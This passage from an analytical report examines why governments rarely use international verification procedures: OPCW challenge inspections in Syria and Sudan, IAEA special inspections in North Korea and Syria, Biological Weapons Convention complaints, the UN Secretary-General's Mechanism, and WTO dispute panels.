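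Tucker and Asada both suggest that Washington feared exposing its intelligence and provoking a counter-request. A more basic problem may have been that Washington did not know where to send the inspectors. The accusation Asada quotes lists types of agent but no place, and a challenge inspection needs a perimeter on a map. The treaty can therefore do little for a government that believes a stockpile exists but cannot locate it.

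Cuba accused the United States of breaking the treaty at a specific location, the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Asada concludes that Cuba could legally have requested an inspection. The United States has complete jurisdiction over the base, so it would have been the inspected state, and Cuba would have had to assist the team as host. A request would have been awkward for the United States, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security and the treaty has no such exception. Cuba never made a request. Its reasons are not on record, but the accusation had almost no downside for Cuba, while an inspection might have cleared the United States and led to an inspection of Cuba itself.

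The most obvious occasion for a challenge inspection was in Syria, which joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed more than 1,400 people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of the declared stockpile left the country in June 2014. Chemical attacks continued, many with chlorine, which is legal for industrial use but banned as a weapon. Greengarden cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government of Bashar al-Assad.

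In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. These went further than routine inspections but lacked the surprise of a challenge inspection. The OPCW announced the first visit on 19 January 2017, Syria postponed it for security reasons, and the inspectors arrived on 25 February. They did not see every area. Inspectors found no evidence of a violation on that visit or on another in November.

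On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at Barzah. Greengarden takes up the disarmament specialist Paul Walker's question of why the allies had not requested an inspection if they knew enough to choose their targets.

Part of the answer is that the allies said they wanted to punish the use of chemical weapons and discourage more of it, and they believed they already had the facts. An inspection would have given Syria several days to clear the buildings and would have depended on its cooperation during a war. Greengarden's argument is stronger for the years before Douma, when the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Later events suggest that there was something to find. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's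 cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that the organisation was working with Syria's new authorities to destroy weapons left over from Assad's rule, more than twelve years after the declared stockpile had gone.

### What a requester risks

A request could expose intelligence sources, even though the treaty does not require the requester to name them. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected that anything a government told the Council would leak, and they thought inspectors would need fairly precise information to do their job. A requester could pass details to the team privately through its observer, but the inspected state may infer from the coordinates of a secret building alone that it has an informant. Greengarden replies that Syrians had posted thousands of videos of attacks, so nobody needed to reveal secrets. That is a good answer for an allegation of use,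 but it helps much less with hidden production, because a video of victims does not show where the weapon was made or stored.

Another worry is that inspectors will find nothing and the suspect will claim to be innocent. Asada thinks this weighed heavily with the United States, which would have found it harder to justify acting alone against a country that inspectors had just visited. The Barzah case supports this. After the missile strikes, Greengarden used the two clean inspections to question the choice of target, even though the inspectors had given long notice and had not seen everything on their first visit. A violator also has little reason to cooperate, and Tucker's experts assumed that it would refuse because it would suffer less for that than for being caught. The treaty partly addresses this by requiring the report to describe any obstruction and letting the requester ask again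 as often as it likes. A government that needs a clear public result may still prefer an unresolved suspicion to an ambiguous report.

Greengarden proposes that several states request an inspection jointly to reduce the risk of retaliation, and argues that the Council would probably block a retaliatory request as frivolous. But the red-light rule protects a retaliatory request as much as the original one. Syria would have needed only a handful of friendly or undecided Council members to prevent the 31 votes needed to block its request. The United States would then have had to choose between admitting inspectors and refusing them under the 1998 law, in breach of the treaty. The threat of retaliation therefore deters requests more than Greengarden allows, especially for countries with many secret military and industrial sites.

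Trade secrets matter to a requester mainly because of this risk, since a challenge inspection exposes the inspected state's secrets, not the requester's. The evidence suggests that inspectors can protect these secrets. Mathews notes that the OPCW recorded three minor breaches of confidentiality procedures in 2002, none of which disclosed confidential information. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's facilities concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. But covered equipment, restricted software and locked rooms make an inspection of a guilty state more likely to end without a clear finding.

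The longer members leave the procedure unused, the more drastic a request looks. Tucker's participants observed that after only five years people had come to expect the first inspection to expose a blatant violation. Members also disagree about how readily they should request inspections. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become fairly frequent. India objected that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called them a last resort after consultations. Under the convention, states "should, whenever possible" consult first, but this does not affect their right to request an inspection, which supports Britain's position. But a government that used this right without consulting would offend many of the states whose support it might need later.

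Disuse cannot explain why no government requested a challenge inspection in the first few years, because the other problems caused it initially. It does help to explain why the disuse has lasted. Asada contrasts this with a European agreement on military activities. In 1986, a government could request an inspection under that agreement only if it doubted another's compliance and stated its reasons. By 1994 the participants had dropped both conditions, probably because inspections had become routine.

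Britain had proposed a similar inspection for chemical weapons in 1989, which any member could request without alleging a violation. Developing countries rejected it because they thought it was too close to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors at their factories. South Africa suggested a purely technical procedure of this kind in 2000. Asada proposed that a state request an inspection of a friendly country to make later requests easier, but nobody has tried that either.

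### Does the threat deter?

A more favourable view is that the procedure works without being used. Asada sees deterrence as its main purpose, because a government that can expect inspectors anywhere at short notice will find a secret weapons programme harder to hide and so less attractive. Deterrence works only if an inspection is a real possibility and has a fair chance of finding something.

The rules largely meet the first condition, but members' behaviour undermines it. A government deciding whether to cheat can see that the United States accused Iran for years without requesting an inspection, and that no member requested one after hundreds of attacks in Syria. Britain argued that challenge inspections would be a better deterrent if members used them regularly and openly.

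An inspection also requires money and staff. According to Tucker, the OPCW's only separate budget for challenge inspections in 2002 was an account for analysing samples. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, complains that the United States has not paid its OPCW dues, even though it regards Iran as a chemical weapons threat.

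Syria is the clearest evidence against deterrence. Assad's government joined the treaty, became subject to challenge inspections and went on using chemical weapons. It may have been unusually reckless, and the threat of inspection could still have deterred other governments. The best evidence that the threat works is the American statement that private consultations had often succeeded, since a government may answer questions more readily if an inspection could follow. But the United States did not say which cases it meant or whether anyone had mentioned an inspection. Deterrence may therefore partly explain the lack of requests, but it cannot explain why governments that were convinced of a violation did not request an inspection.

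### What governments used instead

In 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks, the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria. Its investigators visited sites, took environmental and medical samples, and interviewed witnesses and casualties. They had no 84-hour limit, which mattered at Douma because security problems and a hostile crowd kept them out for almost a week. In March 2019 they reported that the Douma attack had involved a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

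Greengarden contrasts such investigations with challenge inspections, which are meant to examine the places where a state makes or keeps weapons. The contrast is too sharp, because Article IX also allows a challenge inspection when use is alleged, so any member could have requested one after Douma. The Mission had a political advantage because the Secretariat could send it without waiting for a government to make a formal challenge. However, the Mission depended on Syrian cooperation for access, and its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

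The UN Security Council filled that gap in August 2015 by creating the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the people, groups or governments behind the attacks. A challenge inspection can establish facts about one state's compliance at one place, but it is not designed to trace an attack to a particular commander or armed group. The Mechanism found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, but it needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia vetoed an extension in 2017. Greengarden attributes the veto to dissatisfaction with the findings. A permanent member of the Council could shut down the Mechanism for naming an attacker, a power no single state has over a challenge inspection.

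In 2018 the OPCW's members gave it the power to attribute attacks, so no veto could block this work. Its new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017. According to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), this was the first OPCW investigation to explicitly blame Damascus for nerve gas attacks. The team could reconstruct an attack three years later, long after a challenge inspection at the site would have lost most of its value. The findings led members to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, and the rights were restored only after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (July 2026).

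A state that believes it is the victim of an attack can also invite OPCW experts to its own territory for a technical assistance visit. Britain did so after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. The following month, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. Such a visit gives the victim independent laboratory results without a Council vote, a negotiation with the accused state or much risk of retaliation. It can identify the chemical, but it doesn't give the experts access to the production site.

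Russia, which regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, has also preferred to invite the OPCW. RIA Novosti's *Россия продолжает диалог с ОЗХО по визиту экспертов, заявил постпред* (2026) reported in September that Moscow was still negotiating with the OPCW over an expert visit to Russia. Moscow expects the visit in 2027, according to Fenin's *Следствие везли* (2026).

### Sudan, 2026

At the 2003 review conference, the United States named Sudan, alongside Iran, as a country whose activities concerned it. In 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in its civil war, and imposed sanctions. The Washington Post later reported that it had obtained videos, documents and text messages pointing to a secret stockpile of chlorine weapons, tests of chlorine bombs and a list of targets. A state requesting an inspection could now base much of its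 case on the newspaper's reporting, and so would need to expose less of its own intelligence.

When the OPCW's members met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told them that the Executive Council was examining the situation in Sudan and that some states had asked for an explanation under Article IX (Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026). She had offered the Secretariat's technical help for Sudan's own investigation and asked members to share any relevant information. Sudan replied that a national committee had begun to check the chemical weapons allegations (allAfrica, *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2026). *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that African states meanwhile left Sudan out of their latest line-up for the Executive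 Council.

A state that receives a request for clarification through the Council has ten days to answer. If the requester finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council may have a group of experts study the available information, though they have no right to visit a site. Any of the governments that asked Sudan for an explanation could have requested a challenge inspection at the same time.

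## Nuclear special inspections and biological weapons complaints

Governments have avoided challenge inspections partly because a request is an open accusation by one state against another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can itself request a special inspection of a place that a government never declared, so no other state has to make the accusation. The agency has still hardly used this power. VCDNP (2019), a research centre in Vienna, found only one case in which the agency had formally demanded access to undeclared places, in North Korea in 1993.

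The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Cuba asked for consultations in 1997, and Russia used both procedures in 2022.

### How the agency asks

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration, normally at agreed points inside declared plants. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the rules for special inspections, which go further. The agency may make one to verify a special report from the state, or if it considers that the information it has "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil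 its responsibilities". According to VCDNP, the agency only has to believe that access would help it do its job, and does not have to show that a site contains nuclear material.

The agency's director general decides whether to request a special inspection. The agency and the state must then consult at once, and the state can decline at first, because the text provides for access "in agreement with" its government. But the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can declare the access "essential and urgent", and the state must then grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can find it in non-compliance and must report that finding to the Security Council. The director general therefore needs the Board's support to overcome a refusal.

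The IAEA formally invoked special inspections three times before 1991, always for declared places, according to a former staff member cited by VCDNP. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared material. In response, the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections in 1992, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, argued in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that some people had misread this phrase to mean that the agency should hold back even when an inspection was needed. He took it to mean that the need would seldom arise, because most states keep their agreements.

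### Romania, 1992

Romania's new government used the procedure to disown its predecessor. On 29 April 1992 it told the agency that scientists under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had secretly experimented with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and asked for a special inspection. The inspectors confirmed that the experiments took place in December 1985 and produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium (United Nations, *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1992), far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

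Romania had broken its agreement by not reporting the experiments, so the Board had to inform the Security Council. The Board did so only "for information purposes" and thanked the government for coming forward. The inspection went smoothly because the people who requested it had nothing to lose from the result.

### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had reprocessed fuel once, in 1990, at a Nyongbyon plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and liquid waste from that work. Both keep traces of how long the fuel was in the reactor, so the samples should have matched each other and the reactor's declared history. From July 1992, the agency found discrepancies in both comparisons. North Korea might therefore have reprocessed other fuel in secret,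 and the agency could not rule out that it had extra plutonium, in "grams or kilograms".

Old waste could help settle how much fuel the plant had processed. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, the officials saw a one-storey building under military control, and later information indicated that it had an underground level nobody had shown them. The agency asked to return and take samples there, and to see another suspected waste site nearby.

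North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on a third party's information, meaning American intelligence. The agency replied that its own measurements had raised the doubts. This put it in a stronger position than most governments that accuse another of hiding chemical weapons, because its laboratory results gave it a reason to inspect that did not depend on intelligence. The intelligence only helped it choose where to look.

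On 9 February 1993 Director General Hans Blix formally requested the special inspection. The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February and told Blix to report back within a month. North Korea put off a decision, citing American and South Korean military exercises and its own "state of semi war", and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council's resolution 825 of 11 May called on North Korea to comply, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records, but imposed no penalty.

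In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT and allowed some limited monitoring. The remaining evidence disappeared in May 1994, according to the IAEA's history of the dispute, when North Korea hurriedly removed the fuel from its small reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing how the reactor had been used. North Korea left the agency in June. A visit by the former American president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and in October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for help with two modern reactors. Inspectors stayed at Nyongbyon to watch the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and the agency never managed to verify the country's 1992 declaration.

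The refusal kept inspectors out of the two sites, but refusing was itself a breach, so the Board could make a finding without knowing what the buildings held. At the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a refusal would have ended the case. The agency cannot punish anyone, so what happened next depended on governments. Wasil (2024) raises this limit in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* as an objection to using the agency as a model for AI. The freeze, which halted plutonium production at the known plants for eight years, came from bargaining with Washington, but without the inspection request there might have been no crisis to bargain over.

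### Why nobody requested one in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said in 2008 that it had been a secret reactor for making plutonium. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found graphite and particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return or visit three other places the agency had linked to the site.

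Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, called Syria a textbook case for such an inspection. The agency was making voluntary requests, which Syria could turn down without penalty, whereas refusing a special inspection would have given the Board grounds to find non-compliance. They also warned that if the agency did not use this power in Syria, it would find it hard to use anywhere. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, had said in November 2008 that "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty". Acton and his co-authors replied that a criminal suspect cannot stop a police investigation by staying silent, but a state can prevent proof of its guilt by keeping inspectors out. The safeguards agreement supports their argument, because its test is whether the agency can verify what a state has declared, and the agency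 plainly could not.

ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, came under similar pressure. Crail reported in *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe* that the American ambassador urged the Board and the agency's staff in September 2010 to consider "all available measures". VOA reported that Amano was non-committal when asked directly about a special inspection.

Several things probably discouraged a request for a special inspection. Acton and colleagues believed that the North Korean crisis had left the agency hesitant, and cautious officials could cite the Board's use of the word "rare". Delay also made an inspection less useful. By September 2010, Amano was warning that information about the site was deteriorating or already lost.

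The IAEA then assessed the destroyed building without further help from Syria. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Amano said the agency "had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion," Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency had obtained the non-compliance finding that a refused special inspection would have produced, without first forcing a confrontation over access.

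After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, it became clear what the substitute could not provide. Samples from 2024 had already contained processed uranium at one of three places connected with the reactor, and in June 2025 the new president granted unrestricted access (Arms Control Today, 2025). In August 2026 inspectors visited Dair Alzour and a second, undisclosed site that Syrian officials had pointed out (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). The agency established that the old government had also hidden a fuel factory and a fuel store (ABC News, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). It found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it reactor fuel. The agency called its investigation a "historic breakthrough" (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA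 chief says*, 2026).

The Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. In *Syria*, Britain's statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) still wanted to know where the material had come from.

Amano was right about the reactor, but his assessment left tonnes of uranium outside anyone's control through a civil war. A special inspection might not have changed that, because Assad's government would probably have refused it, and inspectors needed Syrian officials to lead them to one of the sites in 2026. Acton and colleagues' argument about the precedent is stronger. Any government that wants to resist a special inspection can now point out that the agency did not ask for one even in Syria.

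### Complementary access

The agency also gained a quieter way to reach undeclared places. After the Iraq and North Korea cases, it drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to the safeguards agreement, and the Board approved a model text in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports more about its nuclear industry, including some equipment factories and exports, and accepts short visits called complementary access, usually with a day's notice.

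If the agency has a question about the information or finds an inconsistency in it, the agency can ask to visit a place the state has not declared. The inspectors first take environmental samples, such as wipes of dust that may hold particles of uranium or plutonium. If the samples do not settle the question, they can look around, use radiation detectors and, if the state agrees, take other measures.

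Special inspections and complementary access can take inspectors to the same building, but governments interpret the requests differently. To request a special inspection, the agency has to declare that a state's information is inadequate, which diplomats take as an accusation. Complementary access starts from a question about paperwork, and the agency also plans such visits in countries it does not suspect. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes them as a main way to look for undeclared activities when staff plan a year's work in a country. A request for complementary access therefore does not single out a government, which draws attention to itself only if it refuses.

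The Protocol was in force in 144 states in June 2025, but not in 47 others that had safeguards agreements. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, most of them ordinary inspections, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The agency also used complementary access at three undeclared places in Iran in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025), which is a closer comparison with special inspections. It has never used a special inspection to reach an undeclared place in an unwilling state.

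Iran held up the 2020 visits for months, until the Board called on it to cooperate. A state can also stay outside the Protocol. Syria did, so complementary access was unavailable there when people were debating a special inspection. VCDNP sees other uses for special inspections, for instance when the agency needs documents as well as access, or when a state objects that a question is unrelated to its declarations.

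Neither procedure gets inspectors into a country whose government has decided to keep them out. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not confirm that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied that attacks on the country and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. North Korea made much the same argument in 1993.

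### Complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Its drafters did not create an inspection body, and biological agents are harder to inspect than nuclear material. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample can multiply, so inspectors could not track quantities of bacteria as they do plutonium.

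Article V requires members to consult each other and cooperate to solve problems, either directly or through the United Nations. Later conferences added a formal consultative meeting, which any member can call and all can attend. The meeting can hear evidence and question the accused state, but it has no investigators. It also decides by consensus, so the accused state can block an adverse conclusion.

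Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council and must include all the evidence it can. The other members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Opening one takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it, even when the vetoing country is the one under suspicion. By contrast, stopping a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes a three-quarters majority. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but the Council has largely ignored that rule.

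The veto deterred complaints long before anyone used Article VI. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter with the Soviet government and in public, but did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

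### Cuba's complaint, 1997

Cuba chose the consultative meeting for its complaint that the United States had dropped a crop pest on its territory. On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American government aircraft, a crop-spraying model on its way to Colombia, release something over the province of Matanzas. In December farmers there found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that destroys vegetables and had not appeared in Cuba before. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to the other crew.

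Members met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman, heard both sides, and then sent in written comments. In December the chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. Most of the governments that commented saw no link between the flight and the insects, which were already spreading through the Caribbean and could have arrived with wind or trade.

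The procedure gave Cuba a hearing within months, which is more than most idle bodies have done for any complainant. But the meeting took place ten months after the flight, and nobody had the power to collect insects, inspect the aircraft or interview its pilot. Without an independent investigation, members could only judge which government's account was more believable.

### Russia's complaint, 2022

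Soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It called a consultative meeting, held in Geneva that August and September, and presented documents about research on dangerous pathogens and funding from the US defence department. The United States and Ukraine replied that the funding helped public laboratories store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks. The funding came from a programme that had started by securing Soviet weapons and had once worked in Russia too. The participants did not agree on a conclusion.

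On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI. It proposed a commission of all fifteen Security Council members to investigate and report by the end of November. Russia argued that the United States had not answered its questions properly and that an inquiry was the way to resolve them. China agreed that the allegations deserved an investigation. The United States, Britain and France said that Russia was spreading disinformation to justify its war and had already received answers in Geneva. UN disarmament officials had repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

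The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the proposal, the three Western permanent members opposed it, and all ten elected members abstained.

Russia's proposal to investigate its complaint received only two votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia persuaded none of the elected members, including several that had avoided taking sides over the war. They had good reason to doubt the complaint, because Russia was fighting the country whose laboratories it wanted examined and had publicly used the accusation for months to justify its invasion. It also wanted governments rather than scientists to investigate, and gave them about four weeks. Most governments saw the request as propaganda, and starting an inquiry would have given the accusation some credibility.

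The two obstacles probably reinforce each other. Governments with serious evidence against a permanent member or its ally have little reason to take it to a Council that will refuse to investigate, while those that mainly want publicity can present a defeat as proof of a cover-up. The complaints the Council receives are therefore likely to be weaker than the ones governments never file, which makes later complaints easier to dismiss. This is conjecture, since only one complaint is on record, and the 2022 vote does not show how the elected members would treat a credible case.

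### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The United Nations can also investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, on authority from the General Assembly or the Security Council (Trapp and Tang, 2021, *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*). The General Assembly asked for the mechanism in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988.

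Any UN member can report an alleged attack. The Secretary-General then decides whether to investigate, without a vote by the Council or the Assembly. The Mechanism has no inspectors of its own. The UN keeps a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and the Secretary-General assembles a team for each case. Like the Hague commissions, the Mechanism is a standing procedure for ad hoc inquiries.

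UN teams investigated alleged chemical attacks several times during the Iran–Iraq war and confirmed that the attacks had taken place. Two missions in 1992, to Mozambique and Azerbaijan, did not confirm the allegations. The Mechanism then went unused for two decades.

In March 2013 the Syrian government reported a chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and blamed rebels. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced an investigation a day later. Syria was not yet a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW could not have acted there on its own authority, but it supplied experts to the UN team. France and Britain asked Ban to include other attacks that they suspected the government had carried out. Syria wanted the team to look only at Khan al-Assal, and the argument kept the investigators out of the country until 18 August.

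Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, a few miles from the hotel where the team was staying. The team visited the area within days under temporary ceasefires, interviewed survivors, took blood and soil samples, and examined the rockets. On 16 September it reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets, but later OPCW investigations in Syria were allowed to identify those responsible for attacks.

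The Mechanism has been easier to start because one official makes the decision and no state can veto it. A request also requires less, since a government can report as the victim that people have died from gas, without proving who released it. Syria requested the investigation because it expected to benefit from it. But the inspected party kept control of access, as the five months of waiting show, and the investigators reached Ghouta quickly largely because they were already in Damascus for another case.

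The Mechanism also covers only the alleged use of weapons, which excludes a secret germ laboratory and excluded Russia's allegations about Ukraine. No team has examined an alleged biological attack since the procedure took its present form. Such a case would be harder to investigate than Ghouta, because victims might fall ill days after the attack and investigators would first have to rule out a natural outbreak.

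### Attempts to add verification

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol that would have provided for declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined violator and would expose American commercial and biodefence secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and for two decades members met mainly to exchange information.

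In December 2022, a month after the vote on Russia's complaint, the Biological Weapons Convention's members agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose subjects included compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but allowed it to continue until their next review conference, due no later than 2027. In December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package that would have created one body to follow scientific developments and another to organise assistance, neither of which would have carried out inspections. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but in late 2026 the Convention still had no inspectors.

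## World Trade Organization dispute panels

Any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can make sure that its complaint gets a hearing, whereas a single permanent member of the Security Council can prevent an investigation of a biological weapons complaint. The WTO, founded in 1995, administers agreements among its 166 members on tariffs, subsidies and other trade rules. A government that believes another has broken these rules can ask for a panel, normally of three trade specialists, to decide the matter.

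States often invoke these panels, although people sometimes list them among rarely used international procedures. Members filed 631 complaints from 1995 to the end of 2024, according to the WTO's *Annual Report* for 2025. They filed 13 more in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). By comparison, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states on any subject, took 178 cases between 1947 and mid-2020.

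A panel is closer to a court than to an inquiry, because it decides whether a government broke a rule and, if so, tells it to comply. It must also establish the facts, but this is usually easier than in an arms control case because the dispute is normally about a published law, tariff or subsidy, which the panel can examine without the accused government's cooperation.

### Complaints and panels since 1995

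A dispute formally begins when one member asks another for consultations, so the number of these requests is the official number of complaints. The table uses the WTO's yearly figures.

| Years | Complaints in each year | Total complaints | Panels established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 25, 39, 50, 41, 30 | 185 | 64 |
| 2000–2004 | 34, 23, 37, 26, 19 | 139 | 63 |
| 2005–2009 | 12, 20, 13, 19, 14 | 78 | 44 |
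| 2010–2014 | 17, 8, 27, 20, 14 | 86 | 51 |
| 2015–2019 | 13, 17, 17, 38, 20 | 105 | 73 |
| 2020–2024 | 5, 9, 8, 6, 10 | 38 | 27 |

The 322 panels heard more than 322 complaints, because a single panel handles all complaints about the same matter. In 2009, for example, ten panels took on 13 cases, according to the WTO's *Dispute settlement activity in 2009* (2010). More than half of all complaints have therefore reached a panel. The WTO says the system as a whole has issued more than 350 rulings. Panels still produce reports, but fewer than they used to. They produced nine in 2022 and five in 2024.

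WTO members filed 13 complaints in 2025, the most since 2019, and six of them concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). The increase may not last. The WTO numbers complaints in order, and one Brazil filed in July 2026 was number 646, which makes it only the second of that year.

### From consultations to retaliation

Brazil complained about extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods, which followed two American investigations, one of them about forced labour. Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S* (2026) explains that the two governments have 60 days after a request for consultations to look for a solution. If they fail, the complainant can ask for a panel. Brazil and the United States held talks on 25 September without success, and on 24 November Brazil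 took its request for a panel to the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members. The United States objected, and the committee did not establish a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

An accused government can block a panel only once. If Brazil puts its request on the agenda again, the committee must establish the panel unless every member present agrees not to. Lawyers call this rule reverse consensus. It makes a panel practically certain, because the complainant is a member and would have to join in rejecting its own request. The rule for stopping a chemical weapons inspection is a weaker version, because it does not require unanimity.

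India blocked China's first request for a panel on its high-tech tariffs and solar incentives in May 2026, Third World Network reported, but could only express regret when the WTO committee granted the second. The European Union (EU) refused even to consult with Russia about the EU's carbon border charge, a levy on imports from countries with weaker climate rules, telling members in July 2026 that talks could not be fruitful while Russia was waging war on Ukraine. On 25 September, the committee agreed to Russia's request for a panel (Ziegler, 2026, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*). Refusing consultations does not help the accused government, because if it has not begun talks within 30 days, the complainant can request a panel without waiting the full 60.

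The accused government cannot stall by rejecting panellists either. If the parties have not agreed on names within 20 days of the panel's establishment, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose. The panel receives written arguments, holds hearings and shows the parties a draft. The rules allow it six months, or nine at most, but cases often take much longer. In October 2024, China complained about Türkiye's restrictions on electric vehicles, and members received the panel's report in July 2026. The two governments have repeatedly asked the committee to delay its decision on the report while they look for a settlement.

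The committee must adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it. An appeal can concern only questions of law. Once adopted, the report binds the parties, and the losing government gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If the winner thinks it has not done so, a second panel can check.

As a last resort, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own trade commitments, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser disputes the amount, an arbitrator sets a limit that matches the trade damage. In January 2022, an arbitrator let China retaliate against up to $645 million a year of American trade. Reverse consensus applies here as well, so the loser cannot veto the retaliation. But when a small country retaliates against a large one, it hurts its own importers more than it hurts its opponent,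 so its threat to retaliate is weaker.

### The earlier trade regime

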